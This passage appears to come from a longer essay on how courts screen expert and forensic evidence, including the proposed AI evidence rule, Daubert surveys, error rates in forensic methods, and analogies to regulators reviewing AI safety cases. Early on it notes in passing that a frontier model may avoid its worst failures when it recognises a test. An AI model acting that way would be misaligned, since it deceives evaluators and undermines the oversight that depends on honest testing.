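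Most commentators thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. A few wanted to wait until there was a real problem, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the rule and thought it would serve little purpose. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony, the opposite of what the committee intended. Critics who object in this way fear that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert will encourage parties to do without one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right that the rule would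 have added a hurdle where there is now hardly any, though lawyers might still have taken it as encouragement to go without an expert.

In May 2026 the committee produced a new draft. It covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The draft note suggests what a judge should look into:

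- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- whether its records allow someone to reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it.

If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them. Under the note, however, an expert can instead describe how the developer trained the system and use validation studies to show that it rarely makes mistakes. This is reasonable for facial recognition, where researchers can compare thousands of matches with the right answers. It would help much less with a frontier model's most serious failures, which may be too rare to measure and which the model may avoid when it recognises a test.

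Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment, and that its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reported that the committee was also reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges.

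The next step was an October symposium of litigators and technical experts, held around a committee meeting that PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* lists for the 15th. Its first question was whether the rule was needed at all. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the group Lawyers for Civil Justice urged that the symposium also consider whether anyone can properly test admitted AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project and lists obstacles including the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

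Another solution, which may outlast that one, is to apply the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the ban and its exceptions to AI. He points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules would work, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

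For now, judges have guidance on AI but no special rule. The latest edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the judiciary's research arm produces with the National Academies, has a new chapter on AI. The manual does not bind judges, and its neutrality can be disputed. The judiciary has removed that edition's climate science chapter, and Law360's *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate Chapter* reports that the National Academy of Sciences will review how the chapter came about.

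### England and Canada

English civil courts rely less on excluding unreliable expert evidence. A party needs the court's permission to call an expert, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. A judge normally hears the case without a jury, so the same person decides whether to exclude weak evidence and how much weight to give it. An AI regulator is in much the same position. In English criminal trials, which do have juries, official guidance lists reliability factors that resemble the Daubert criteria. So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that a judge told experts to be open about using AI.

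Canadian courts ask whether expert evidence is necessary as well as relevant. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, they also exclude experts who are unable or unwilling to be impartial. Ontario is also preparing rules on AI evidence. Wilbur (2026) explains in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data and its inputs, and to provide evidence that it is valid and reliable.

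Requiring parties to disclose their prompts is harder, because prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy and the law may protect them as confidential. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the rules, would not force anyone to hand them over, but he told Wilbur that "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence". A regulator could offer a developer the same choice about its unpublished data.

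## Can judges apply the criteria, and what did they change in civil cases?

Chief Justice Rehnquist worried in *Daubert* that judges would have to become amateur scientists. Researchers have since asked judges to explain the criteria, given them flawed studies to assess, and compared how often they excluded experts before and after the 1993 decision. Federal judges seem to have become stricter, but it is much less clear whether their rulings became more accurate.

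### What judges understand

The main evidence comes from *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), which surveyed a representative random sample of 400 state judges. The response rate was 71% for the first part, a telephone interview, and 81% for the second, which judges could answer by telephone or by post. The judges overwhelmingly agreed that judges should screen expert evidence, whichever test their state used. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether a claim could be proved wrong), and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate.

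Response rates that high make it unlikely that the survey missed the judges who knew some science. It may still understate what judges can do in a real case, when they have time to read and lawyers on both sides to explain the evidence. Moreno notes in *Eyes Wide Shut* that 94% of the same judges said *Daubert* was of some or great value to their decisions, so most of them valued guidance they could not fully explain. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, the criterion that requires the least scientific knowledge from a judge.

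A newer survey found the same preference. For *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, Jurs (2015) wrote to 996 trial judges in six states, three that used *Frye* and three that used *Daubert*. Of the judges who answered, 96% called general acceptance helpful and 88% called peer review helpful. Error rate came last of the five criteria, at 70%. Only 158 judges completed the survey, so it probably overrepresents those interested in the subject. Jurs also did not test whether the judges understood the criteria they called helpful.

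An experiment by Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested whether judges notice a bad study when they read one. Florida judges read about a lawsuit over a hostile workplace in which a psychologist wanted to testify about her research. Some judges read about a sound version of the research, and others about a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The experimenters also varied whether a journal had published the work. Neither difference affected the judges' decisions about admitting the testimony.

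A missing control group is a basic flaw, because without a comparison nobody can tell whether the thing under study made any difference. However, the judges in the experiment had no opposing lawyer to point it out, and they saw evidence from only one field. *Judges' Daubert Decisions* (2024), a review of the research, concludes that little is still known about how judges carry out this screening.

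### How judges reason about error

Few judges can explain an error rate, but Meixner and Diamond (2014), in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, found that judges still consider error. They looked beyond the phrase "error rate" in judges' rulings for what they call implicit error rate analysis, in which a judge considers whether the expert's method is likely to produce mistakes. For example, a judge who distrusts a tyre expert because the expert cannot tell roughly how far a tyre has run, as in *Kumho Tire*, is reasoning about error in this sense, even if nobody has calculated a rate.

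This kind of reasoning predicted whether the judge admitted the evidence, and it appeared more often for experts in some disciplines than in others. Meixner and Diamond conclude that judges work hard to assess methods directly rather than just checking for peer review and general acceptance.

This finding and the survey result can both be true. Gatowski and colleagues asked judges to show that they understood a concept in the abstract, whereas a judge who writes a ruling has usually read the other side's detailed attack on the expert and can adopt whichever criticisms seem convincing. The ruling may also present the judge's reasoning as more orderly than it was. So Meixner and Diamond's finding is good evidence that judges can follow an argument about method once someone has made it, but weaker evidence that they could find the faults alone. Judges rarely try to do so in practice. Federal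 judges surveyed in 1998 said they had raised an undisputed question of admissibility themselves in only 3% of trials.

### Did judges exclude more experts?

Dixon and Gill (2002), in *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, examined 399 opinions that federal trial judges wrote between 1980 and mid-1999. According to Jurs's summary of their figures, the likelihood that an expert's reliability was at issue was 68% to 71% in the four years before *Daubert* and 76% to 89% in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find the expert unreliable. They discussed general acceptance and peer review more than any other criteria.

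The weakness of this method is that judges write opinions mainly about disputes. Many rulings on evidence never appear in a published opinion, and most lawsuits settle before a judge has to rule on the evidence. Two-thirds of the state judges in Jurs's survey said that lawyers challenged an expert's reliability in no more than 5% of cases with experts. Those judges sat in different courts in a later period, but the contrast shows that published opinions are a misleading sample of ordinary cases.

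Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, avoided that problem by asking judges about their most recent civil trial with expert witnesses, whether or not it had led to a published opinion. They surveyed all active federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, in 1991, before *Daubert*, and again in 1998. Judges had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25% of the trials described in 1991 and 41% of those described in 1998. The share of judges who said they held pre-trial hearings on expert evidence rose from 51% to 77%.

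The reasons judges gave for excluding testimony had changed much less. In 1998 the most common reasons (judges could give more than one) were that the testimony was irrelevant (47%), that the witness was unqualified (42%) and that the testimony would not help the jury or judge decide the case (40%). The figure for unreliable methods was 18%. Judges cited a lack of peer review, testing or general acceptance in fewer than 8% of the cases in which they excluded evidence, and problems with falsifiability or error rate in fewer than 2%. *Daubert* seems to have made judges more willing to exclude experts, mostly on grounds they already used.

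This may partly reflect who the experts were. Fewer than 8% of them came from scientific specialties such as chemistry or toxicology. More than 40% were doctors or mental health specialists, and economists were the most common single profession. The 1998 survey also came just before *Kumho Tire* confirmed that the duty to screen covered experts of every kind.

Both surveys relied on judges' memories and their willingness to reply, and the response rate fell from 65% to 51%. They also covered only trials in which at least one expert testified, so they missed cases that a judge ended after excluding the plaintiff's only expert. The true increase in exclusions was therefore probably larger than the surveys show.

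A rise in exclusions does not show that judges were excluding the right experts. If 30 of every 100 experts are unreliable, a judge who excludes 41 might catch all 30 and lose 11 good ones, while a judge who picks 41 at random would catch about 12 and lose 29 good ones. Both would have the same exclusion rate in a survey. Dixon and Gill acknowledged this limit in their own work. Moreno quotes them as finding that judges screened more actively, but that whether this led to "better outcomes has not been determined".

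### Did the wording of the test matter?

State courts hear most injury lawsuits, and each state can choose its own test. If the Daubert criteria themselves make a difference, states that adopted them should have diverged from states that kept *Frye*. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Cheng and Yoon (2005) found a way to check this without reading any opinions.

When the parties to a lawsuit live in different states, the defendant can often move the case from state court to federal court, but must do so within 30 days of receiving the claim. If the state court still uses *Frye*, a defendant who thinks *Daubert* is tougher on plaintiffs' experts has a reason to prefer federal court, where *Daubert* applies. That reason disappears once the state adopts *Daubert*, so the number of cases moved should fall.

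Cheng and Yoon first compared Connecticut, which switched to *Daubert* in 1997, with the neighbouring eastern counties of New York, which kept *Frye*. Their annual counts make it possible to compare the three years before the switch with the three years after it:

| | Share of cases moved, 1994–1996 | Share of cases moved, 1998–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut (switched to *Daubert*) | 0.31% | 0.30% |
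| Eastern New York (kept *Frye*) | 0.57% | 0.70% |

The New York rate rose by almost a quarter while Connecticut's barely changed, which is the direction one would expect if the test mattered. But Connecticut defendants moved only about 55 cases a year, and Cheng and Yoon found that the difference was not statistically significant.

They then analysed 16 states from 1994 to 2000, comparing each state with itself over time and allowing for changes that affected all states in a given year. They estimated that following *Daubert* reduced the share of cases moved by a negligible 0.005 percentage points. When they gave more weight to states with more cases, they again found no significant effect. Cheng and Yoon took this as strong support for the view that a state's choice of test makes no practical difference.

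That is a little too strong, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.18 percentage points to a rise of 0.17. Connecticut's rate was only about 0.3%, so the study could have missed a change equal to half of the cases moved there. The estimate also depends on just five of the 16 states, the ones that switched during the period. The figures include every kind of injury lawsuit, even ordinary car accidents, where the test for scientific evidence hardly matters. Cheng and Yoon wanted to examine product lawsuits separately, but state and federal clerks had classified them so inconsistently that some rates came out above 100%.

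Still, a large effect would probably have shown up. Cheng and Yoon discuss the plausible explanation that *Daubert* alerted judges everywhere to bad science, including judges in states that formally rejected the ruling. This fits well with Gatowski's finding that judges supported screening whichever test their state used. If this explanation is right, being told to look critically at experts changed judges' behaviour more than the list of criteria did. Cheng and Yoon therefore suggest paying more attention to how judges decide and how best to teach them about scientific methods.

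### Where screening worked, and who paid for it

The exclusion of the experts in the Bendectin lawsuit looks right in hindsight. Samuel Gross, a law professor, describes a scientific consensus that the drug probably does not cause birth defects. The judges could ask why the families' experts disagreed with all the published studies, which were done by researchers with no part in the lawsuit, without having to work out the drug's effects themselves. Screening seems most trustworthy when, as here, there is a large body of independent research and the judge only has to notice that an expert has departed from it without a good explanation.

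A ruling that an expert has too little data is much less informative when few people have studied the question. If nobody has examined the workers exposed to a new solvent, a judge may rightly find that a toxicologist has too little data to blame the solvent for a worker's illness. The worker then loses because she has the burden of proof, but the ruling is not evidence that the solvent is safe.

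For this reason, critics object that *Daubert* mainly made it more expensive for injured people to sue. They are right that the burden falls unevenly. *Expert Testimony*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that scientific proof of cause is crucial to product injury claims. A defendant who gets the plaintiff's expert excluded may therefore win outright, and Cheng and Yoon describe the effects in federal courts as "decidedly pro-defendant". Plaintiffs also have more experts to pay for. In the trials that Krafka and colleagues examined in 1998, plaintiffs called an average of 2.5 experts each, compared with 1.9 for defendants.

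Lawyers changed their behaviour in ways that must have made lawsuits more expensive. Krafka and colleagues also surveyed lawyers from those trials, and 54% said that since *Daubert* they had filed more pre-trial motions to exclude the other side's experts. A plaintiff has to pay lawyers to answer such a motion even if it fails. 40% of the lawyers said they were more involved in preparing their own experts' testimony, and 22% said they hired experts earlier.

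The evidence that higher costs were the *main* effect is weaker. Judges and lawyers ranked the expense of experts second in a list of 12 common problems, but judges had already put it among the top two in 1991. Only 21 judges and 22 lawyers said it had become more of a problem in the previous five years, although few answered that question. The average number of experts per trial fell from 4.8 to 4.3. But a survey of trials leaves out the people critics worry about most, those whose lawyers turned them away because an expert would cost too much.

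None of these studies measured how many of the excluded claims were true, so they can't show whether the shift towards defendants was fair. Schwartz and Silverman (2006) argue that *Daubert* has done too little, because judges apply it too unevenly to keep bad science out.

Strict screening protects the company in an injury lawsuit, but it would work against a developer under a safety case regime, where the developer has the burden of proof. Smaller developers might then complain, as plaintiffs do, that they cannot afford the experts and studies needed to pass the screen, even if their models are safe.

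### Would a regulator's staff do better?

Regulatory staff who know too little science would probably behave like the judges in the surveys, supporting strict review in principle but relying on whether other experts accept the method and whether a journal has published it. These are poor guides to frontier models because many of the tests are too new for experts to have a settled opinion, and developers keep some of the best evidence private. Such staff might also be impressed by 1,000 test runs without a severe failure.

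Staff with good statistical training should do better on the criteria that judges found hardest. They would see how little those runs prove about rare failures and ask what the developer had compared its results with. But training would not replace the help judges get from the opposing side, which pays its own experts to find flaws. The judge only has to decide whether their criticism is fair. A regulator reviewing a safety case alone has to find the flaws itself, mostly in documents the developer chose and wrote.

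A regulator should expect those documents to have gaps, even when the rules forbid gaps. Among the lawyers in Krafka's survey who had received an expert's written report from the other side, 44% said it left out some of the expert's opinions and 30% said it did not include the basis for the opinions. These lawyers had an interest in complaining, but they also had the right to question the expert under oath before the trial. Still, 83% of the judges who had experience with such reports said they led to better-informed questioning. A regulator would need a similar power to question the people who ran a developer's tests.

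A regulator can also test its reviewers before relying on them. It could adapt Kovera and McAuliff's experiment by giving reviewers safety cases that are identical except for a planted flaw, such as a missing comparison or a set of test runs that are all variants of one scenario. If the reviewers approve the flawed versions as often as the sound ones, the regulator needs different reviewers or an outside team to attack the argument.

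## Why did courts keep admitting forensic methods that had not been validated?

Judges used the Daubert criteria to exclude experts who blamed a drug or a chemical for an injury, but they kept letting prosecutors' experts tell juries that a hair or bite mark matched the defendant, or that a bullet matched the defendant's gun. Hardly anyone had measured how often those experts were wrong. This is the clearest failure of the criteria, because they included both testing and error rate, and some of the defendants were innocent.

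DNA testing exposed the problem. By 2016 it had cleared 342 people after conviction, including 20 sentenced to death, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), by Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld, reviewed 137 trials of people cleared in this way. In 82 of them, or 60%, a prosecution analyst had given testimony that the science did not support. Since all these defendants were innocent, the figure can't show how often analysts overstate their evidence in ordinary trials.

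A review of FBI hair examiners comes closer, because it selected cases that involved hair comparison, whether or not the defendant was innocent. The first results, released in 2015, covered 328 cases. Examiners gave scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the trials where their evidence counted against the defendant, though many of those defendants may still have been guilty. Because 26 of the 28 examiners made this kind of mistake, the fault probably lies in how the field trained them and what it allowed them to say.

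### What two scientific reviews found

Congress ordered the first major review, the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). In 2016, PCAST published a narrower study of methods that compare a sample from a crime scene with one from a suspect.

Bite-mark analysis had the worst results. In a study by the examiners' professional board, 38 examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and answered three basic questions about each, such as whether it was a human bite. At least 90% of them agreed on all three answers for only 8 of the 100 injuries. In other studies, examiners who tried to identify the biter typically named a wrong person more than 10% of the time. PCAST concluded that the method was far from valid and advised against spending much money on trying to make it valid.

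Hair examiners compare features such as colour and pigment under a microscope. The National Research Council found no scientific support for using this method to identify an individual without DNA from the cell nucleus. Earlier, in 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 cases in which examiners could not tell two hairs apart, and in 9 of them (11%) the hairs came from different people. The 11% is a share of declared matches, so it would have been higher if more of the suspects had been innocent.

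Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Their professional association tells them to declare a match when two sets of marks are in "sufficient agreement". The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) called this circular, because the association defines agreement as sufficient when the examiner is convinced that the marks are extremely unlikely to have different origins. In 2009 the National Research Council found too little research to say how reliable the method was. In 2016 PCAST found only one well-designed study and said that at least two were needed.

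Fingerprint evidence held up better, though not as well as its reputation suggested. In *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, Koehler (2018) cites a 2009 criticism that the standard method does not guard against bias or ensure that two examiners reach the same result. A 2004 case had already shown both weaknesses. An FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, and the FBI detained him for two weeks. The examiner had reinterpreted five of his seven original points of comparison to fit Mayfield's print. A second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, confirmed it.

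### How to measure an examiner's error rate

PCAST calls a method foundationally valid if empirical studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that have been measured and are good enough for its intended use. "Repeatable" means that an examiner who sees the same samples again reaches the same result, and "reproducible" means that different examiners reach the same result from the same samples. Even if a method is foundationally valid, the court still needs to know whether it has what PCAST calls validity as applied, meaning that the examiner in the case can use the method well and did so.

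If a method consists of fixed steps, researchers can check each step separately. But most forensic comparison depends on an examiner's judgment, which nobody can inspect directly, so researchers use black-box studies, which test only the examiners' answers. They give many examiners many pairs of samples whose origin the researchers know, and count the mistakes. The researchers should fix their analysis plan in advance, and people with no stake in the result should run or oversee the study.

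Such a study measures the false positive rate, which is the share of pairs from different sources that examiners wrongly call a match, and the sensitivity, which is the share of pairs from the same source that they correctly call a match. Together these determine how strongly a match points to the suspect. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a match is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely if the suspect is the source as if he is not, so it multiplies the odds that he is the source by 18. If the other evidence puts those odds at 1 to 1,000, the match raises them to about 1 to 56, and he is still probably not the source. One study of bite marks found a false positive rate of 15.9%. At that rate, a match would multiply the odds by only about six, even if examiners never missed the true biter.

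FBI scientists and their colleagues published the best-known black-box study in 2011. They tested 169 fingerprint examiners on 100 pairs each, drawn from 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs hard, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. On those pairs, examiners who reached a conclusion declared 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons, a rate of 0.17%, or 1 in 604. The 95% upper bound was 0.33%, or 1 in 306, and PCAST thought juries should hear this higher number because the true rate could reasonably be that high. When pairs came from the same finger, examiners wrongly said they came from different fingers 7.5% of the time. Examiners were therefore far more likely to miss a true match than to declare a false one, which is the safer error in a criminal trial.

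About seven months later, the researchers gave 75 of the examiners some of the pairs again, including four that had produced false matches, and nobody repeated those four errors. A second examiner who doesn't know the first one's answer would therefore probably catch many mistakes, but PCAST warned against calculating the benefit as if two examiners' errors were independent. Butler and Finelli had given the same warning about backup software.

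A second study, by the Miami-Dade police, found 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors. Leaving those out would lower the upper bound to 1 in 73, but PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results, and a clerical error can also lead to a wrongful conviction. Two reasonable studies of the same method gave upper bounds that differed by a factor of 17.

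Examiners in studies like these also know they are being tested, which is the human version of evaluation awareness. A laboratory could instead slip test samples into ordinary casework. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) reports promising results from a few laboratories that tried this, but many others would struggle to disguise the samples because their analysts see details of the crime and can talk to the investigators.

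### Does "inconclusive" count as an error?

The one firearms study that met PCAST's standard came from the Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory with no ties to the police. It gave 218 examiners 15 problems each, using cartridge cases from 25 new pistols of the same model. In ten of the problems, the samples came from different guns. Examiners correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 of these comparisons and declared a false match in 22. In the other 735, about a third, they answered "inconclusive". The error rate depends heavily on what one does with those answers:

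| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a correct answer | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave it out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count it as an error | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST left out the inconclusive answers because an examiner who testifies against a defendant has normally reached a conclusion. Defenders of the field can add that some cartridge cases carry too few clear marks, so "inconclusive" is the honest answer. Critics reply that every pair in the study had a true answer, and that examiners who know they are being tested can protect their scores by answering "inconclusive". If the same examiners reach conclusions more readily in real cases, a study will understate how often they match a cartridge case to the wrong gun.

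Counting all 735 inconclusive answers as errors is too strict, since an inconclusive answer does not match anyone's gun to a crime. But leaving them out is safe only if examiners are about as cautious in casework as they were in the study, which the study cannot establish. Anyone who reports the error rate should also give the number of inconclusive answers.

The design of earlier firearms studies hid how often examiners make false matches. In four of them, the gun that fired each test sample was always among the candidates, so an examiner could succeed by picking the closest one. Examiners answered "inconclusive" only 0.2% of the time and made about one false match in 5,000 conclusive answers. In the Ames study, where the right gun might be absent, the false-match rate was 1 in 66. Five of the 218 examiners in that study made 20 of the 22 false matches, so the average rate is a poor guide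 to any one examiner's accuracy. A court would need that person's own test results.

The dispute has affected at least one important ruling, *Abruquah v. State* (2023). A divided Supreme Court of Maryland held that a trial judge should not have let a firearms examiner testify without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The majority applied the Daubert criteria, which Maryland had adopted in 2020, and doubted the published error rates partly because of the inconclusive answers. It accepted that an examiner could say the marks were consistent with that gun, but in the language of *Joiner*, the studies left an analytical gap between similar marks and a definite identification.

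### Why DNA evidence turned out differently

In the late 1980s, prosecutors also began using DNA evidence before laboratories had consistent rules for deciding whether two samples matched or for calculating the chance of a coincidental match. Many people called the evidence infallible at the time. In *People v. Castro* (1989), a New York murder case, independent experts for both sides agreed after a long pre-trial hearing that the DNA evidence was not scientifically reliable, and the judge excluded the match.

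Scientists, including some from the FBI and the National Academy of Sciences, then worked to improve the methods by agreeing on which places in the genome to compare and measuring how common each variant is. Everyone has two variants at each place, one from each parent. If two different variants have frequencies p and q in the population, the share of people with that pair is 2pq, or 4% for frequencies of 10% and 20%. Analysts multiply the shares for all the places they compare. Three places with a 4% share give about 1 in 16,000, and the 13 places that American laboratories used in 2016 typically gave less than 1 in 10 billion.

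The multiplication assumes that the variants are independent, which is not quite true because people with shared ancestry tend to share variants. But scientists could measure this effect, and statisticians have formulas to correct for it. In 1996 a National Research Council committee judged that the true figure was probably within a factor of ten of the calculated one, although more recent work suggests a larger difference.

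Laboratories also needed standards, because human error is far more likely than a coincidental match. German police spent years hunting a woman whose DNA had turned up at more than 40 crime scenes, before finding that the DNA came from a worker at the factory that made their swabs. Laboratories that use the FBI's national database must check for contamination and test their analysts twice a year. PCAST found that even DNA analysis was not valid when analysts relied on their own judgment to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA.

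This success was probably due to the thousands of biologists who already used DNA analysis in medicine and agriculture, could recognise poor work, and did not depend on prosecutors for their living. Bite-mark analysis had no comparable group. The National Research Council also credits steady federal funding for DNA research. The *Daubert* criteria cannot explain the success, because the judge in *Castro* ruled four years before *Daubert*, in a state that used the *Frye* test.

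The ruling also mattered because it gave laboratories a reason to improve. Koehler points out that practitioners in older forensic fields had little reason to answer their academic critics while trial judges admitted the evidence and appeals courts upheld those decisions.

### How the field and the courts responded

Prosecutors and forensic organisations attacked the 2016 review. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 American prosecutors and their staff, wrote to President Obama to dispute its logic. According to Koehler, the association argued that forensic methods are partly "technical" or "specialized" knowledge and therefore need not meet the standard for science. This argument is weak because *Kumho Tire* had already required judges to ensure that all experts are reliable, whatever their field.

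The FBI objected that PCAST had ignored numerous published studies. PCAST (2017) answered its critics in an addendum. It had collected more than 2,000 papers, and it explained why it set aside the studies that the field cited most. The Justice Department had asked it to consider a new firearms study, but that study tested only 31 examiners and mainly compared different makes of gun, which are much easier to tell apart. A stronger objection is that PCAST's threshold, which required two good studies, was arbitrary. The rule is sensible, but Skene notes that scientists build up evidence of validity gradually and that no fixed point separates a doubtful method from a sound one.

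Courts mostly looked for a compromise. Some judges let examiners describe the similarities between two samples but not say how likely the samples were to have come from the same source. This keeps examiners from overstating their evidence, but it leaves jurors to guess how strongly the similarities point to a common source, and most jurors think forensic science is extremely accurate. Skene suggests that judges make sure jurors are told about error rates, either through instructions or by another expert.

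Reform at the federal level was slower. In 2017 the Justice Department let its National Commission on Forensic Science expire. Under the notes to the December 2023 amendment to Rule 702, forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective. This guidance partly corrects what examiners say, but it doesn't require anyone to run the missing validation studies.

### Testing the explanations

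The best-documented cause is that courts relied on precedent. The National Research Council quotes a legal treatise on firearms evidence, which says that appeals courts deferred to trial courts, trial courts left the matter to juries, and later appeals courts deferred to earlier ones. Koehler finds that courts commonly admitted bite marks because other courts had done so. Precedent explains why bad methods stayed in use, but not why judges first admitted them. AI regulators have few precedents yet, but they would create the same problem if they approved each model because they had accepted the same kind of argument for the last one.

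Judges also made the mistake of asking a method's own practitioners whether it was accepted. The court in *Frye* had looked to physiologists and psychologists, not to people who made their living from lie detectors. If a judge asks bite-mark examiners whether their method works, they will naturally say yes. The history of DNA evidence supports this explanation, because much of the useful criticism came from scientists outside the crime laboratories. AI safety evaluation has part of the same problem, since developers design many of the tests they rely on, but outside researchers also criticise those tests in public.

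Many criminal defendants have no expert of their own. In *Castro* the defence did have independent experts, and they persuaded even the prosecution's experts. A defence lawyer without such help can still cross-examine, but Skene doubts that this works well against a subjective method, because the lawyer cannot see how the examiner reached the conclusion. The companies that defeated weak experts in civil cases could afford to hire strong ones, which may largely explain why the same rule worked so differently for them. One famous DNA case and a comparison with civil trials suggest, but do not prove, that the lack of defence experts helped unvalidated methods get admitted. A regulator that reviews a developer's safety case without an outside critic is in almost the same position as a court that hears no defence expert.

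Claims of zero error made testing seem unnecessary. In 2008 Judge Jed Rakoff asked a firearms examiner for the error rate of his method. The examiner said it was zero, because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction. A conviction doesn't show that the examiner was right, especially if his testimony helped produce it. Fingerprint examiners made the subtler claim that the method itself never failed and that any mistake was the fault of the person using it. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was 1 in 11 million.

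Such claims probably misled jurors more than judges. In an experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors put the chance of a false fingerprint match at 1 in 5.5 million. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) found that judges also tend to underestimate forensic error rates, but by much less than the public does. A judge could also ask, as Rakoff did, how the rate could possibly be zero. AI developers mostly avoid such claims and publish many of their models' failures, but a report of 1,000 clean test runs can give readers the same false impression.

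The remaining explanation is that judges did not want to lose evidence they found useful. The National Research Council suggests that some courts avoided demanding rigorous research because the forensic fields could not have produced it. Some practitioners told PCAST that excluding bite-mark evidence might make it harder to convict the guilty. That concern has some force, since many of the people a weak method implicates are guilty. But a method with a high error rate also leads investigators to pursue the wrong person while the real offender stays free.

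This explanation fits the timing better than ignorance does. After 2009, and certainly after 2016, any judge could read what was wrong with these methods, yet Garrett (2018) still wrote in *Forensic Fail?* that judges had largely abdicated their duty to screen them. It also helps explain why a judge could exclude DNA evidence in 1989. DNA was new, so few convictions depended on it, whereas a ruling against fingerprints would have cast doubt on a century of convictions. The same condition is strongly present in AI safety evaluation, because a regulator that rejects a developer's argument may keep a valuable product off the market, and the consequences of rejection grow as more people come to depend on earlier models approved on the same evidence.

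## How can a non-expert judge an argument between experts?

When a regulator brings in an outside critic, the developer's scientists will respond, and officials who could not check the original argument must then decide which side is right.

Learned Hand, later an admired American judge, described this difficulty in 1901. Courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, but when the experts disagree, the jurors have to choose between opinions that rest on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Hand thought courts should instead get advice from a neutral board of experts. The Supreme Court had already remarked in 1858 that opposite expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount", a line the philosopher Susan Haack quotes in *Trials & tribulations*. Jurors can choose the witness who seems more credible, but Saks (2023) calls this "more of an illusion than a solution".

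In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), the legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued that the losing side in a trial is entitled to a verdict that is not correct merely by luck, as it would be if a juror believed the right toxicologist only because he sounded confident. Brewer considered several ways a non-expert might choose between experts, including second-guessing the science, looking for faults of logic, watching the witnesses' manner and comparing their credentials. He concluded that these often provide no good reason to prefer one expert when both are well qualified. His solution was to have someone with scientific training make the decision. A regulator can hire such people more easily than a court can, but a good statistician may still be a novice at interpreting a model's internal activity.

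### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic. A novice usually cannot share an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but may still have reasons to think that one expert's case is better than another's. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. An official could consider these if, for example, a developer's scientist said that the company's 1,000 test tasks resemble real use and an outside critic disagreed.

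The official may be unable to judge most of the technical premises, but she can notice whether each side answers the other. If the critic points out that no test lasted more than an hour while customers run the model for days, and the scientist never responds, that counts somewhat in the critic's favour. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority. It can mislead because a coached speaker may answer smoothly without knowing more, and Brewer warned that lawyers pay well for a convincing manner. It can also take expertise to tell a real rebuttal from an irrelevant one.

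Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the official thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and knows that experts like these endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability to 80%. A second expert, Y, who agrees with the first, X, multiplies the odds again by

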